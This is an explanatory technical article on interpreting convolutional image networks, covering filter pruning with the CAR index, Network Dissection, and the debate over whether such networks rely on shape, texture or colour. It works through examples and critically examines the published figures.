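# Interpreting convolutional networks through filter pruning and through filters trained to be interpretable

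## How convolutional filters work and how they are inspected

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model used mostly for images. It passes an image through a series of layers and outputs a probability for each class of object it can recognize. Each layer contains many filters, which are small arrays of numbers. Training on labelled images sets these numbers automatically. A trained network has hundreds or thousands of filters, and many of them detect patterns that are hard to describe in words. This is a problem wherever people have to trust the output, such as in medical imaging.

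Researchers have tried two ways of making filters easier to interpret. One is to delete the filters a network can do without and study the rest. The other is to change the training so that each filter has a meaning a person can state. Two papers from autumn 2017 are examples. In *Interpreting Convolutional Neural Networks Through Compression*, Abbasi-Asl and Yu (2017) deleted filters one by one from a trained network, each time choosing the filter whose removal reduced accuracy the least, a measure they call the classification accuracy reduction (CAR) index. They then examined which kinds of filter were removed and which remained. In *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017) added a training penalty called the filter loss, which pushes each filter to respond to a single part of a single kind of object, such as the head of a cat.

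### Convolution and feature maps

To a computer, a greyscale image is a grid of brightness values. A filter is a smaller grid, often 3 by 3, of learned numbers, the weights. The network lays the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the brightness beneath it, and adds up the nine products. The sum is the filter's response at that place. Suppose the filter has −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right, and the patch is dark except for a bright right-hand column:

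| Filter row | Patch row | Products |
|---|---|---|
| −1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 8 | −1, 0, 8 |
| −1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 8 | −1, 0, 8 |
| −1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 8 | −1, 0, 8 |

The products add up to 21. On a patch of even brightness, say 5 throughout, the left column contributes −15 and the right column 15, so the response is 0. The filter therefore detects vertical edges with the dark side on the left. An edge with the bright side on the left gives a negative response.

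The network then slides the same filter across the whole image. On a 5 by 5 image in which every row is 1, 1, 1, 8, 8, a 3 by 3 filter fits in nine positions, and the nine responses form a new grid, called the feature map, in which every row is 0, 21, 21. High values mark where the pattern occurs. Because the weights are the same at every position, the filter detects the edge wherever it is.

Two more steps usually follow. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes them for the networks of its time. A rectified linear function sets every negative response to zero. Max pooling, which is optional, shrinks the map by keeping only the largest response in each small neighbourhood.

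The next layer takes these feature maps as its input. Each of its filters has a slice of weights for every input map, so a 3 by 3 filter that follows a layer of 96 filters has 3 × 3 × 96 = 864 weights. The filter responds to combinations of features, such as a corner, where a vertical edge meets a horizontal one. It also covers more of the original image. Two successive 3 by 3 layers cover a 5 by 5 patch, and three cover a 7 by 7 patch.

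### From edges to a class label

Zeiler and Fergus examined what the stacked layers respond to in an eight-layer network. They trained it on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes, for 70 passes through the data. Filters in layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edge and colour. Layer 3 responded to textures, such as mesh, and to text. Layer 4 was more class-specific, with filters for dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 responded to whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in varied poses. The lower layers settled within a few passes, while the upper ones needed 40 to 50.

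Networks differ in how they use the last feature maps. In the network of Zeiler and Fergus, the last convolutional layer yields 256 maps of 6 by 6, and all 9,216 values go into fully connected layers, in which every output is a weighted sum of every input. ConvNeXt, a newer design described in *Slimmable ConvNeXt* (2026), averages each map into one number and then computes one weighted sum per class. Suppose one filter responds to fur and averages 2.0 on a photograph, while another responds to wheels and averages 0.1. If the class "cat" weights them 1 and −1 and the class "car" weights them −1 and 1, the scores are 1.9 and −1.9. A softmax function turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, which here gives 98% for the cat and 2% for the car. A person who knew what each filter responded to could follow this calculation, but a real network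 may have 2,048 filters and 1,000 classes, with no labels showing what each filter responds to.

Four families of network recur in this literature. Yann LeCun's group developed LeNet around 1990 to read handwritten digits. AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest with an error rate of 16.4%, against 26.1% for the runner-up. It has 96 filters in layer 1, 256 in layer 2, 384 in each of layers 3 and 4, and 256 in layer 5. VGG, from Oxford in 2014, has a similar design but more layers, and its best-known version, VGG-16, uses 3 by 3 filters throughout. ResNet, from 2015, adds the input of each block of layers to the block's output. These skip connections make it possible to train much deeper networks, but they also complicate interpretation. Zhang and colleagues left ResNet out of their tests because skip connections usually make a single feature map contain the patterns of several filters.

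AlexNet is the most studied of the four, and its later layers also detect more complex patterns. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) report in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* that, among the filters human raters could describe, the number for colours fell from 36 in layer 1 to 12 in layer 5, while the number for objects rose from 2 to 114.

These are old networks by now, and for large vision models the field has mostly moved to transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them as a sequence. Convolutional networks persist where memory and power are short. Etcibasi and Cinbis (2026), in *You Don't Need Aligned Representations*, still describe them as the architecture of choice for such hardware, thanks to decades of optimisation. *DINOv3* (2025) reports on convolutional networks that learned from a transformer with seven billion parameters, with small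 devices in mind. Medicine is the other stronghold. Goodmaker, Bhandari and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer*, found ResNet-type networks in 64 of 127 studies that classified photographs of the mouth, either as the main model or as a comparison. (Their search reached back to 2015, so the count describes a decade of practice and not only the present.)

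### Looking at the patches that excite a filter

The simplest way to find out what a filter detects is to run many images through the network and collect the patches that give the strongest responses. Zeiler and Fergus showed the top nine for each filter they examined. Abbasi-Asl and Yu did the same with one million patches and then sorted the filters by eye into groups that seemed to detect similar things.

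The method is easy to apply, but it leaves the interpretation to the viewer. Zeiler and Fergus give the example of a layer 5 filter whose nine patches appear to have little in common. Their reverse network, which projects a response back onto the pixels that caused it, showed that the filter responded to the grass in the background and not to the objects in front. Nine patches out of a million also show only a filter's strongest responses. The filter might respond at half strength to something quite different that doesn't appear among them.

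The features that activate a filter most strongly may also differ from those the network relies on to classify an image. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over test images and recorded how the output changed. In a picture of a car, the strongest filter in layer 5 responded to text on the bodywork, but the probability of the correct class was most sensitive to covering the wheel. A strong response is therefore a poor guide to a filter's importance. One way to measure importance directly is to delete the filter and test how the network's performance changes.

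Interpreting patches also takes human time. Three people wrote the descriptions that Zhou and colleagues used for each filter. Each person looked at the filter's top patches, wrote a short phrase and rated their own confidence. The most common phrase became the filter's description, or the one with the highest confidence rating if all three disagreed. Zhou and colleagues note that this process does not scale to networks the size of ResNet.

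### Network Dissection

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced the human viewer with a set of labelled images. This collection, Broden, covers 1,197 concepts in six categories: colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark exact pixels, and a pixel can have several labels. For example, a pixel on a black cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

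The procedure treats each filter as if its job were to outline a concept. It begins by running every image through the network and pooling all of the filter's responses, from all positions in all images. It then sets a threshold that only the top 0.5% of them exceed. With 10,000 images and a 10 by 10 feature map there are a million responses, and 5,000 lie above the threshold. Since a feature map is much coarser than the image, the next step enlarges it to the size of the labels and fills in the values between grid points by interpolation. Every pixel above the threshold now belongs to the filter's region. The last step compares this region with the labelled region for each concept, using a score named intersection over union (IoU):

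IoU = pixels in both regions ÷ pixels in either region

Both counts are sums over the whole dataset, restricted to images that have some label of the same category. The following invented numbers show the calculation for one filter and the concept "wheel", which belongs to the category of parts:

| Image | Filter's region | Labelled wheel | In both | In either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 300 | 500 | 200 | 600 |
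| Bicycle | 100 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Cat with labelled legs | 250 | 0 | 0 | 250 |
| Total | 650 | 800 | 250 | 1,200 |

The score is 250 ÷ 1,200, or about 0.21. Without the response to the cat it would have been 0.26, so responses in the wrong place lower the score. Bau and colleagues accept a filter as a detector for a concept if the score exceeds 0.04, and if several concepts pass, they label the filter with the highest-scoring one.

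That cut-off is lenient. With regions of the same sizes as in the example, an overlap of 56 pixels would have been enough, which is less than a tenth of the filter's region. A low cut-off makes some sense because the top 0.5% of responses cover a small area, while a label like "sky" can fill half a picture. Bau and colleagues also found that changing the cut-off changes how many detectors a network has but not how networks rank. The scores are therefore more reliable for comparing two networks than for calling a given filter a wheel detector.

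The labels also limit the procedure. A filter that detects something outside the 1,197 concepts scores badly, even if its pattern is clear to a person. A label can also match the right pixels but describe them oddly. For one filter in layer 4 of AlexNet, the procedure returned "crosswalk" where a human had written "horizontal lines".

### Filters with more than one meaning

Filters are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated patterns. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a filter in an ordinary network that responds to both the head and the leg of a cat. Because Network Dissection keeps only the best label, it could label such a filter "head" and omit the leg.

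In *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) describe a related problem called filter-class entanglement, in which each filter in an ordinary network responds to many classes and each class depends on many filters. They regard this as one of the main reasons such networks are hard to interpret.

A filter can have either of these two problems without the other. A filter that detects only wheels has one clear meaning, but it helps identify cars, buses and bicycles. The filter for cat heads and cat legs mixes two patterns even though it is used for a single class. A method that fixes one problem may therefore leave the other, and the studies do not all address the same one.

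Researchers use two quantities from information theory to measure how closely a filter and a class are connected. The first, entropy, measures uncertainty. For outcomes with probabilities p, it is the sum of −p log₂ p, in bits. If someone draws an image at random from a set of two cats and two cars, the entropy of its class is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. If all four images are cats, the entropy is 0.

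Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. Suppose a filter is tested on two images of cats and two of cars, so the class of a randomly chosen image has 1 bit of entropy. If the filter fires on both cats and neither car, its response determines the class, so the remaining entropy is 0 and the mutual information is 1 bit. If it fires on one cat and one car, its response doesn't reduce the uncertainty, and the mutual information is 0. If it fires on both cats and one car, it is silent for one image in four, and that image must be a car. When it fires, the odds are two to one for a cat, which leaves 0.92 bits of entropy. The average remaining entropy is ¾ × 0.92 = 0.69 bits, so the mutual information is 0.31 bits.

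Liang and colleagues calculate the mutual information between a filter's average response and each class. Zhang and colleagues calculate it between a filter's feature maps and a set of ideal maps with a single peak. In both cases, it measures how strongly two variables are related, but not whether one rises or falls with the other. A filter that fires on everything except cats has as much mutual information with the class "cat" as one that fires only on cats, though few people would call it a cat filter.

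### Pruning a finished network or training a legible one

Pruning removes parts of a trained network. Many methods remove single weights, which saves memory but leaves the filters in place with some of their weights missing. Abbasi-Asl and Yu argue that the filter is the smallest meaningful component of a convolutional network, so pruning meant to help people understand the network should remove whole filters, which they call structural compression. Deleting a filter also deletes its feature map and the corresponding slice of every filter in the next layer. If that layer has 256 filters of 3 by 3, this removes another 2,304 weights.

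Accuracy usually drops after such a cut, and fine-tuning, which is further training of the remaining network, can recover some of the lost accuracy. But fine-tuning also complicates interpretation because it changes the weights of the remaining filters, so a filter that detected arches before may detect something slightly different afterwards.

Post-hoc interpretation methods, such as top patches and Network Dissection, explain a network after it has been trained. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025) contrast these methods with networks whose structure provides an explanation along with the prediction. They object that a post-hoc explanation may not match what the network really computes. Liang and colleagues instead object that a post-hoc method leaves an entangled filter just as entangled, even if it describes the filter accurately.

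Training filters to have a clear meaning avoids that objection but creates other difficulties. Zhang and colleagues expected to lose a little accuracy, since the filters have to be interpretable while also classifying well. Ji and colleagues warn that a structure designed to be readable may not have meaningful contents, because without explicit constraints its values can still reflect accidental correlations in the data.

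Pruning falls between describing a trained network and training filters to be interpretable. It changes the network, but it starts from filters that ordinary training produced. Without fine-tuning, the remaining filters keep their weights, so a polysemantic filter that isn't removed is still polysemantic. If a pruned network is easier to understand, it must be because there are fewer filters to inspect or because of which filters remain.

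## Removing filters that contribute least to accuracy

Abbasi-Asl and Yu (2017) introduced the CAR index in *Structural Compression of Convolutional Neural Networks Based on Greedy Filter Pruning* and used it to shrink three networks. In their short paper from that autumn, they looked more closely at what the shrinking had removed. Their journal article, *Structural Compression of Convolutional Neural Networks with Applications in Interpretability* (2021), combines the two papers and revises some of the numbers.

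### The CAR index

Accuracy here means the share of test images for which the network gives the highest probability to the correct class. Let N be the trained network, and let N(−i, L) be the same network without filter i of layer L and without that filter's connections to the next layer. The classification accuracy reduction is the difference between the two accuracies:

CAR(i, L) = Acc(N) − Acc(N(−i, L))

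If a network's classification accuracy falls from 57.0% to 56.4% when one filter is deleted, that filter has a CAR of 0.6 percentage points. The CAR is negative if the network does better without the filter. The idea comes from Leo Breiman's similar way of rating input variables in random forests, a method that combines many decision trees.

Older pruning methods remove the filters whose incoming or outgoing weights have the smallest average size. This is quick because it requires no images, but weight size is only indirect evidence of what a filter contributes. CAR measures each filter's contribution to accuracy directly.

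The pruning algorithm works on one layer at a time:

1. Choose a layer and a target compression ratio, which is the original number of filters divided by the number that remain.
2. Delete one filter, measure the accuracy, and put the filter back. Do this for every filter in the layer.
3. Permanently remove the filter with the lowest CAR.
4. Fine-tune the smaller network, if desired.
5. Return to step 2 and compute new scores for all remaining filters. Stop when the layer reaches the target ratio.

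This kind of algorithm is called greedy because it makes the best available choice in each round and never revises it. Abbasi-Asl and Yu computed the scores on half of the ImageNet test images and reported the final accuracy on the other half to avoid overstating the pruned network's accuracy.

Their fine-tuning takes 500 training steps and leaves the weights in the layer being compressed unchanged. The next layer, which has lost some of its inputs, has the highest learning rate, and the remaining layers train at a tenth of that rate. This partly addresses the concern that fine-tuning alters the filters a person wants to interpret, because the surviving filters keep their weights. In any layer after the first, however, their inputs may shift a little because the earlier layers do change.

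The repeated scoring is slow. The first layer of AlexNet has 96 filters, so the first round takes 96 accuracy measurements, the second takes 95, and removing all the filters one at a time takes 4,656. On a single graphics card, a round took 45 minutes on average and the whole layer took 72 hours. Abbasi-Asl and Yu report that they could remove up to five filters per round without losing accuracy, which cut the time to 14 hours. They note that training AlexNet on the same card could take weeks. Larger layers need many more measurements. Reducing layer 3 from 384 filters to 214, one at a time, takes 50,915 measurements.

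### Why the scores need recomputing

Suppose a layer has four filters. Two of them detect the same diagonal edge, one detects curves and one detects a colour. The network's accuracy is 57.0%, and the scores, which are invented for this example, are in percentage points:

| Filter | CAR at the start | CAR after removal of "diagonal 1" |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal 1 | 0.1 | removed |
| Diagonal 2 | 0.2 | 9.0 |
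| Curve | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Colour | 1.0 | 1.2 |

At the start, both diagonal filters have low scores, because each can replace the other. A method that ranked the filters once and removed the two lowest would delete both. The first deletion would lower accuracy by 0.1 points and the second by another 9.0, to 47.9%.

The greedy algorithm also removes "diagonal 1" first, which leaves the accuracy at 56.9%. It then recomputes the scores. The other diagonal filter no longer has a substitute, so its score rises to 9.0, and the colour filter now has the lowest score. After two removals the accuracy is 55.7%, and the layer still has one diagonal filter and one curve filter.

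A low score is easy to misread. In the example, "Diagonal 1" scored lowest even though its pattern is the most valuable in the layer. A low CAR means that removing the filter barely reduces accuracy, either because its pattern is of little use or because other filters supply the same information. The first round of scores cannot distinguish these two cases.

Even with recomputation, the greedy method probably misses the best set of filters, as Abbasi-Asl and Yu acknowledge. The choice between two filters that both look expendable in one round might matter ten rounds later. Checking every possible set is infeasible, since there are more than 10²⁷ ways to choose 48 filters out of 96. They suggest genetic algorithms, among other search methods, as a possible improvement.

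### The cost in accuracy

AlexNet classifies 57% of ImageNet images correctly. Abbasi-Asl and Yu pruned each of its five convolutional layers until accuracy had fallen to 54%, and counted the filters that were left. They did the same with the older methods based on weight size. The table gives the better of the two weight-based results for each layer, with compression ratios in brackets:

| Layer | Original filters | Left by weight size | Left by CAR | Left by CAR with fine-tuning |
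|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 88 (1.09) | 82 (1.17) | 58 (1.66) |
| 2 | 256 | 217 (1.18) | 189 (1.35) | 153 (1.67) |
| 3 | 384 | 334 (1.15) | 287 (1.34) | 214 (1.79) |
| 4 | 384 | 332 (1.16) | 279 (1.38) | 225 (1.71) |
| 5 | 256 | 220 (1.16) | 171 (1.50) | 176 (1.45) |

Without fine-tuning, CAR removes between 15% (layer 1) and 33% (layer 5) of a layer's filters for a loss of three points of accuracy. With fine-tuning, it removes up to 44%, in layer 3. In layer 5, oddly, the fine-tuned network needed slightly more filters than the one without fine-tuning.

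Pruning by CAR does better than pruning by weight size in every layer, but by less than the article claims. Its text reports an advantage in compression ratio of 21% to 43%, while the filter counts give 7% to 29%. Abbasi-Asl and Yu needed 67 filters in layer 1 to keep 54% accuracy without fine-tuning in the first paper, but 82 in the journal article.

The differences grow with more pruning. When half of a layer's filters were removed, accuracy was 16% (layer 5) to 25% (layer 2) higher with CAR than with the best weight-based method. Fine-tuning then brought accuracy back to between 50% and 52%. The article's graphs include fine-tuned results only for CAR, though, so they don't show how well the simpler methods, or even random removal, would do with the same retraining.

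These figures all describe a network with one compressed layer and four intact ones. Someone who wants to understand the whole network would need to prune all five layers, and the losses add up. When Abbasi-Asl and Yu compressed layers 1 and 2 together, accuracy fell to 51%, a drop twice as large as for either layer alone. If compressing each of the other three layers also lowered accuracy by three points, it would fall to about 42%.

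The advantage of CAR also depends on the network. On LeNet, which reads handwritten digits, it did no better than pruning by weight size. Both methods kept accuracy close to the original until there were fewer than 8 of the 20 filters left in the first layer, or fewer than 10 of the 50 in the second. But they kept different filters. They shared only four of the eight filters each kept in the first layer, where chance would give about three, and six of the ten in the second, where chance would give two. At least in the first layer, quite different sets of filters can give about the same accuracy, so we can't assume that the surviving filters are the ones the task requires.

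ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 75% to 72% when Abbasi-Asl and Yu used CAR to remove half the filters in its first layer, which was 15% better than pruning by weight size. With milder pruning, the methods performed about the same. CAR also had almost no advantage when they pruned a layer inside a block with a skip connection. Removing every filter in that layer reduced accuracy by less than 15%, and by less than 5% after fine-tuning, because information could still pass through the skip connection. A low CAR in a ResNet may therefore reflect the skip connection around a filter more than the filter itself.

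The abstract of the journal article says that the compressed networks keep their diversity with "an order of magnitude fewer filters", but the largest reduction in the table, from 384 filters to 214, is less than twofold. The storage that a single layer takes up shrank by a factor of 8 to 21, but most of this came from Deep Compression, a separate technique that leaves the number of filters unchanged. It sets small weights to zero, rounds the others to a limited set of values and stores common values in shorter codes. According to Abbasi-Asl and Yu, Deep Compression alone shrinks the layers by a factor of about 5 to 12 without any loss of accuracy. The first paper reported even larger savings, of 42-fold for layer 1 and 43-fold for layer 2.

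The three-point loss is an average, and losses differed between classes. Abbasi-Asl and Yu write that accuracy remained comparable for many of the 1,000 classes, but by their count only 37% (layer 5) to 49% (layer 2) of classes lost three points or less, depending on which layer they compressed. Their first paper gave lower shares, 18% for layer 1 and 24% for layer 2. Anyone who studies the pruned network is therefore studying one that handles many classes noticeably worse than the original. Later work on pruning examined this problem in more detail.

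### Which filters the algorithm removed

The argument that pruning helps interpretation depends on which filters are removed. If they are mostly near-copies of other filters, the smaller network detects the same variety of patterns with fewer filters, and a person can study it with less effort. Removing filters that detect unique patterns also simplifies the network, but only by reducing what it can detect.

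To find out, Abbasi-Asl and Yu used the groups into which they had sorted the filters by eye. They pruned layer 2 until accuracy reached 54%, which removed 103 of the 256 filters. In layer 3 the same procedure removed 170 of 384. Both numbers match the runs with fine-tuning. The algorithm tended to keep at least one filter from each visual group, and they conclude that it had identified redundant filters. The losses varied a great deal between groups:

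| Layer | Visual group | Filters in the group | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Diagonal patterns | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | Anti-diagonal patterns | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | Curves | 9 | 1 |
| 3 | Diagonal patterns | 7 | 2 |
| 3 | Dog heads | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | Blobs | 8 | 4 |

The survival of at least one filter in each group is weak evidence for this conclusion, because random deletion would usually have the same result. The 256 filters in layer 2 form 20 groups, with an average of about 13 filters each. Removing 103 filters at random would eliminate a whole group of eight less than 0.1% of the time, and a whole group of three about 6% of the time.

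The diagonal filters are more informative, but they suggest that visual similarity is a poor guide to redundancy. Removing filters at random would spare all 14 diagonal and anti-diagonal filters in layer 2 less than once in a thousand tries, so the algorithm does seem to favour them. (Among 20 groups, a few will look striking by chance, so the true odds are less extreme.) Abbasi-Asl and Yu take this as a sign that diagonal patterns are important in layer 2. But if the eight diagonal filters really duplicated one another, the algorithm should have removed most of them, as it removed the copy in the toy example, and it kept all eight. They may look alike to a person and still differ in ways the network uses, such as their exact angle or the width of the edge they detect.

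The groups are also uncertain because they rest on human judgement. In the autumn 2017 paper, Abbasi-Asl and Yu divided the same layer into 30 groups and counted 102 removed filters, but the journal article has 20 groups and 103 removed filters. With fewer groups, it is easier for every group to keep at least one filter. The journal article's main figures show only 11 of the 20 groups for layer 2, which contain 21 of the 103 removed filters, and nine groups for layer 3, which contain 19 of the 170.

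The second finding is that most colour filters have low CAR scores. The filters of the first layer work directly on the red, green and blue values of the image, so their weights can be displayed as small pictures. Those with high scores show stripes and edges at various angles and widths. Abbasi-Asl and Yu count 15 colour filters among the first 20 that the algorithm removed from layer 1, and 14 among the first 20 from layer 2. The count for layer 1 is 17 in both 2017 papers. Abbasi-Asl and Yu infer from the removal of so many colour filters that shape is often of primary importance for recognizing objects.

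If three quarters of the layer's filters were colour filters, a random 20 would include about 15 of them. The main text of the article doesn't give the actual proportion, but the human descriptions that Zhou and colleagues collected allow a rough estimate. In those descriptions, 36 of the 96 filters in AlexNet's first layer are labelled as colours. At that rate, a random 20 would include seven or eight colour filters. The algorithm removed about twice as many, so the preference is probably real, although two separately trained copies of AlexNet may have different numbers of colour filters.

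But the preference could have either of the two causes of a low CAR score. Colour may contribute little to recognizing objects, or AlexNet may have many similar colour filters and be able to lose several as long as a few remain. The first 20 removals can't distinguish these explanations, because many colour filters may remain at that point. The accuracy losses on individual classes suggest that colour has some value. In the first paper, Abbasi-Asl and Yu noted that most of the classes on which the original network outperformed the compressed one are known for their colours, such as the European fire salamander, the lorikeet and the spiny lobster.

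### Naming filters by the classes that need them

CAR gives each filter a single number, which says nothing about what the filter detects. Abbasi-Asl and Yu therefore introduced a second version, class-wise CAR, which measures the same loss separately for each class of images:

CARᶜ(i, L) = accuracy on class c − accuracy on class c without filter i of layer L

Suppose deleting a filter lowers the accuracy on pictures of steep arch bridges from 70% to 50% and raises the accuracy on mailbags from 40% to 42%. The class-wise CAR is then 20 points for the bridges and −2 for the mailbags. With 1,000 classes, every filter has 1,000 such scores. The names of the classes with the highest and lowest scores describe the filter. The method works best in the later layers, because filters there respond to more complex patterns that are easier to match with object names.

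Abbasi-Asl and Yu illustrate it with three filters from layer 5 of AlexNet, all of them among the most important in that layer by ordinary CAR. For each one they compare the top and bottom five classes with the nine patches that excite the filter most:

- The first filter matters most for classes such as steep arch bridges and soup bowls. Its patches show smooth elliptical curves, which are less common in the classes with the lowest scores, such as mailbags and altars.
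- The second matters most for classes that contain patterns like the head of an insect or a bird.
- The third matters most for classes whose pictures show a single long tool, especially musical instruments such as the oboe and the banjo.

The class scores show where the network depends on a filter, which the patches cannot show. Here the two agree, so there are two separate reasons to believe the description.

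The method still leaves much of the interpretation to a person. Someone has to notice that "steep arch bridge" and "soup bowl" both involve curves, which is much easier after looking at the patches. Duplicate filters are also a problem again. If two filters both detect birds' heads, removing either one does little harm to the network's accuracy on birds, so both get low scores for those classes. The method works best for strong filters that have no substitute, such as the three examples.

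The class-wise scores may also be noisy. ImageNet has at most 100 test images per class, and Abbasi-Asl and Yu used half of the test set to compute CAR. If they did the same for the class-wise scores, each image accounted for at least two percentage points of a class's accuracy. Among 1,000 scores this coarse, some will be high or low by chance, and a top-five list will tend to include them. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the three examples, since their lists match the patches. Learning how often the lists make sense would require a larger sample of the layer's 256 filters.

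### Shape, texture or colour

Removing colour filters doesn't show that shape is important to the network, because the network may rely on texture instead. Texture means patterns that repeat over a surface, such as fur, bark or woven cloth. A filter that ignores colour and detects fine diagonal stripes may respond to the edge of a roof or to the weave of a basket.

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether people and networks recognize objects by shape or by texture. Both recognized greyscale pictures of objects as well as the colour originals, which agrees with the finding that colour filters are expendable. The researchers then used style transfer to make 1,280 images in which shape and texture belong to different classes, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They had people and networks classify these images and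 calculated the shape bias, which is the share of answers naming the shape's class among those naming either the shape's or the texture's class.

People chose the shape in 95.9% of these cases. AlexNet chose it in 42.9%, GoogLeNet in 31.2%, ResNet-50 in 22.1% and VGG-16 in 17.2%. AlexNet, the network behind the colour-filter finding, chose texture least often of the four, but still more often than shape. A network that has little need of colour can therefore still favour texture over shape.

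Much of this preference comes from training. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) trained AlexNet on random crops of photographs, a common practice, and got a shape bias of 28.2%. Training on the centre of each photograph instead gave 37.5%. They suspected that random crops make shape less reliable because they often cut off part of the outline. With ResNet-50, they combined larger crops with colour changes, blur, noise and longer training, which raised the shape bias from 19.5% to 62.2%, while accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

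Hermann and colleagues also found that the later layers contained more information about shape than the networks' answers reflected. A filter may therefore detect a shape that has little influence on the output.

Later studies questioned the test with conflicting images. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the transferred textures also carry colours and pieces of outline, and cover the background as well as the object. Participants in the original experiment also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues also distinguish which cue a network follows when cues conflict from how much it depends on each cue in ordinary pictures.

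They therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured how much of its original accuracy a network kept. To disturb shape they cut 800 images into squares and shuffled them. A grid of 3 by 3 breaks up the overall outline, and a grid of 6 by 6 also breaks up the parts. To weaken texture they smoothed the image with a filter that preserves strong edges, and to remove colour they used greyscale. A ResNet-50 with standard training and 20 human volunteers kept the following shares:

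| Weakened cue | ResNet-50 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Overall shape | 83% | 97% |
| Shape of parts | 28% | 76% |
| Texture | 80% | 98% |
| Colour | 92% | 100% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on the shape of parts. A ResNet-50 trained with a more modern recipe kept 62% of its accuracy when they shuffled the small squares of each image, so this dependence also varies with training. Their result fits the interpretation of the pruned filters better than the earlier experiments do, especially the survival of filters for curves and diagonal edges.

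Two papers from 2026 reopened the dispute. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds to the criticism of the conflicting images, many of which are hard to recognize. When convolutional networks could choose from all the labels they had learned, they named the shape's class in only 4% of cases on average and the texture's in 21%. The shape bias also doesn't measure how well a network uses either cue. A network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same score as one that gets 80% and 20% right.

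Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, instead criticized Burgert and colleagues' comparison. Shuffling an image into 36 squares may destroy more information than smoothing it does, in which case a larger loss of accuracy doesn't prove a greater dependence on shape. To put both kinds of damage on one scale, they described each image with a fixed set of hand-designed measurements and divided the spread between the averages of the 16 categories by the spread within the categories. Their damage index is the fraction by which altering the images lowers this ratio, so a fall from 2.0 to 1.5 gives an index of 0.25.

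Jiang and colleagues compared blurred images with warped ones. At equal values of the index, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping, which suggests that they depend more on texture. But blurring also affects shape, which weakens this evidence. In the researchers' own check, blurring reduced one measure of edge structure to 57% of its original value. They accept that the conclusion holds only for the alterations, networks and images they used.

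The order of shape and texture remains open, and the CAR results cannot settle it. There is more agreement on colour. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, greyscale did the least damage to every network, and ResNet-50 kept 88% of its accuracy. But these tests used 16 broad categories, such as "bird" and "car". Colour matters more on the full 1,000 classes of ImageNet, because a network can recognize a bird without colour more easily than it can recognize a lorikeet. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, report that greyscale lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-34 on these classes from 73.9% to 62.4%, a loss of about one sixth. This fits the list of classes that lost accuracy when Abbasi-Asl and Yu pruned AlexNet.

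How much colour matters also depends on what the images show. Burgert and colleagues ran the same tests on networks trained on medical images and found that removing colour substantially reduced performance on most of the datasets. Abbasi-Asl and Yu recommend their method for medicine, among other fields, and on medical images their algorithm might well keep the kind of colour filters that it removed first from AlexNet.

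## Measuring redundancy from weights and isolating the subnetwork behind one feature

The CAR index requires many accuracy measurements and preserves only the network's overall accuracy. Other methods use different criteria to choose what to remove, and some preserve something other than accuracy. Several work with kernels instead of whole filters. A kernel is the slice of a filter's weights that applies to one input feature map.

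| Approach | What it removes | What it preserves | What a reader can study afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel clustering | Similar kernels | The network's accuracy | Which feature maps need many different kernels |
| Feature-preserving pruning | Kernels with little effect on one chosen filter | That filter's responses | How the network computes those responses |
| Weight-sparse training | Most connections, during training | Part of a language model's ability to predict text | Small circuits for simple tasks |

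### Kernel sparsity and entropy

In *Exploiting Kernel Sparsity and Entropy for Interpretable CNN Compression*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2018) estimate the importance of a feature map from weights alone. They define a feature map as important if it responds over a large area and that area contains much of the information in the image. Measuring this directly would require computing every feature map for the whole training set, so they use two substitutes calculated from the weights.

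Suppose the next layer has N filters. Each has one kernel for feature map c, so N kernels take that map as input. The first substitute, kernel sparsity, stands for the area and is the sum of the absolute values of all the weights in these kernels:

s_c = Σ |W_n,c|, summed over the N kernels

The name is confusing, because a high value means large weights, which is the opposite of sparse. The value is linked to the area because each training step changes a kernel in proportion to the responses in its input map. If the map is mostly zero, these changes are small, and weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, pulls the kernel towards zero.

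The other substitute, kernel entropy, stands for the information in the area. For each kernel, Li and colleagues add up the distances to its five nearest neighbours among the N kernels. They divide each sum by the total for all kernels, which gives shares p_1 to p_N, and compute the entropy of these shares:

e_c = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

They take a low entropy as a sign that the kernels are diverse and extract different information from the map. But the formula uses only each kernel's share of the total distance, so a low entropy shows only that a few kernels stand apart from the rest. Four kernels with distance sums of 1, 1, 1 and 1 have an entropy of 2 bits. If the sums are all 9, the kernels differ far more from one another, but the entropy is still 2 bits. With sums of 1, 1, 1 and 9, it falls to 1.2 bits.

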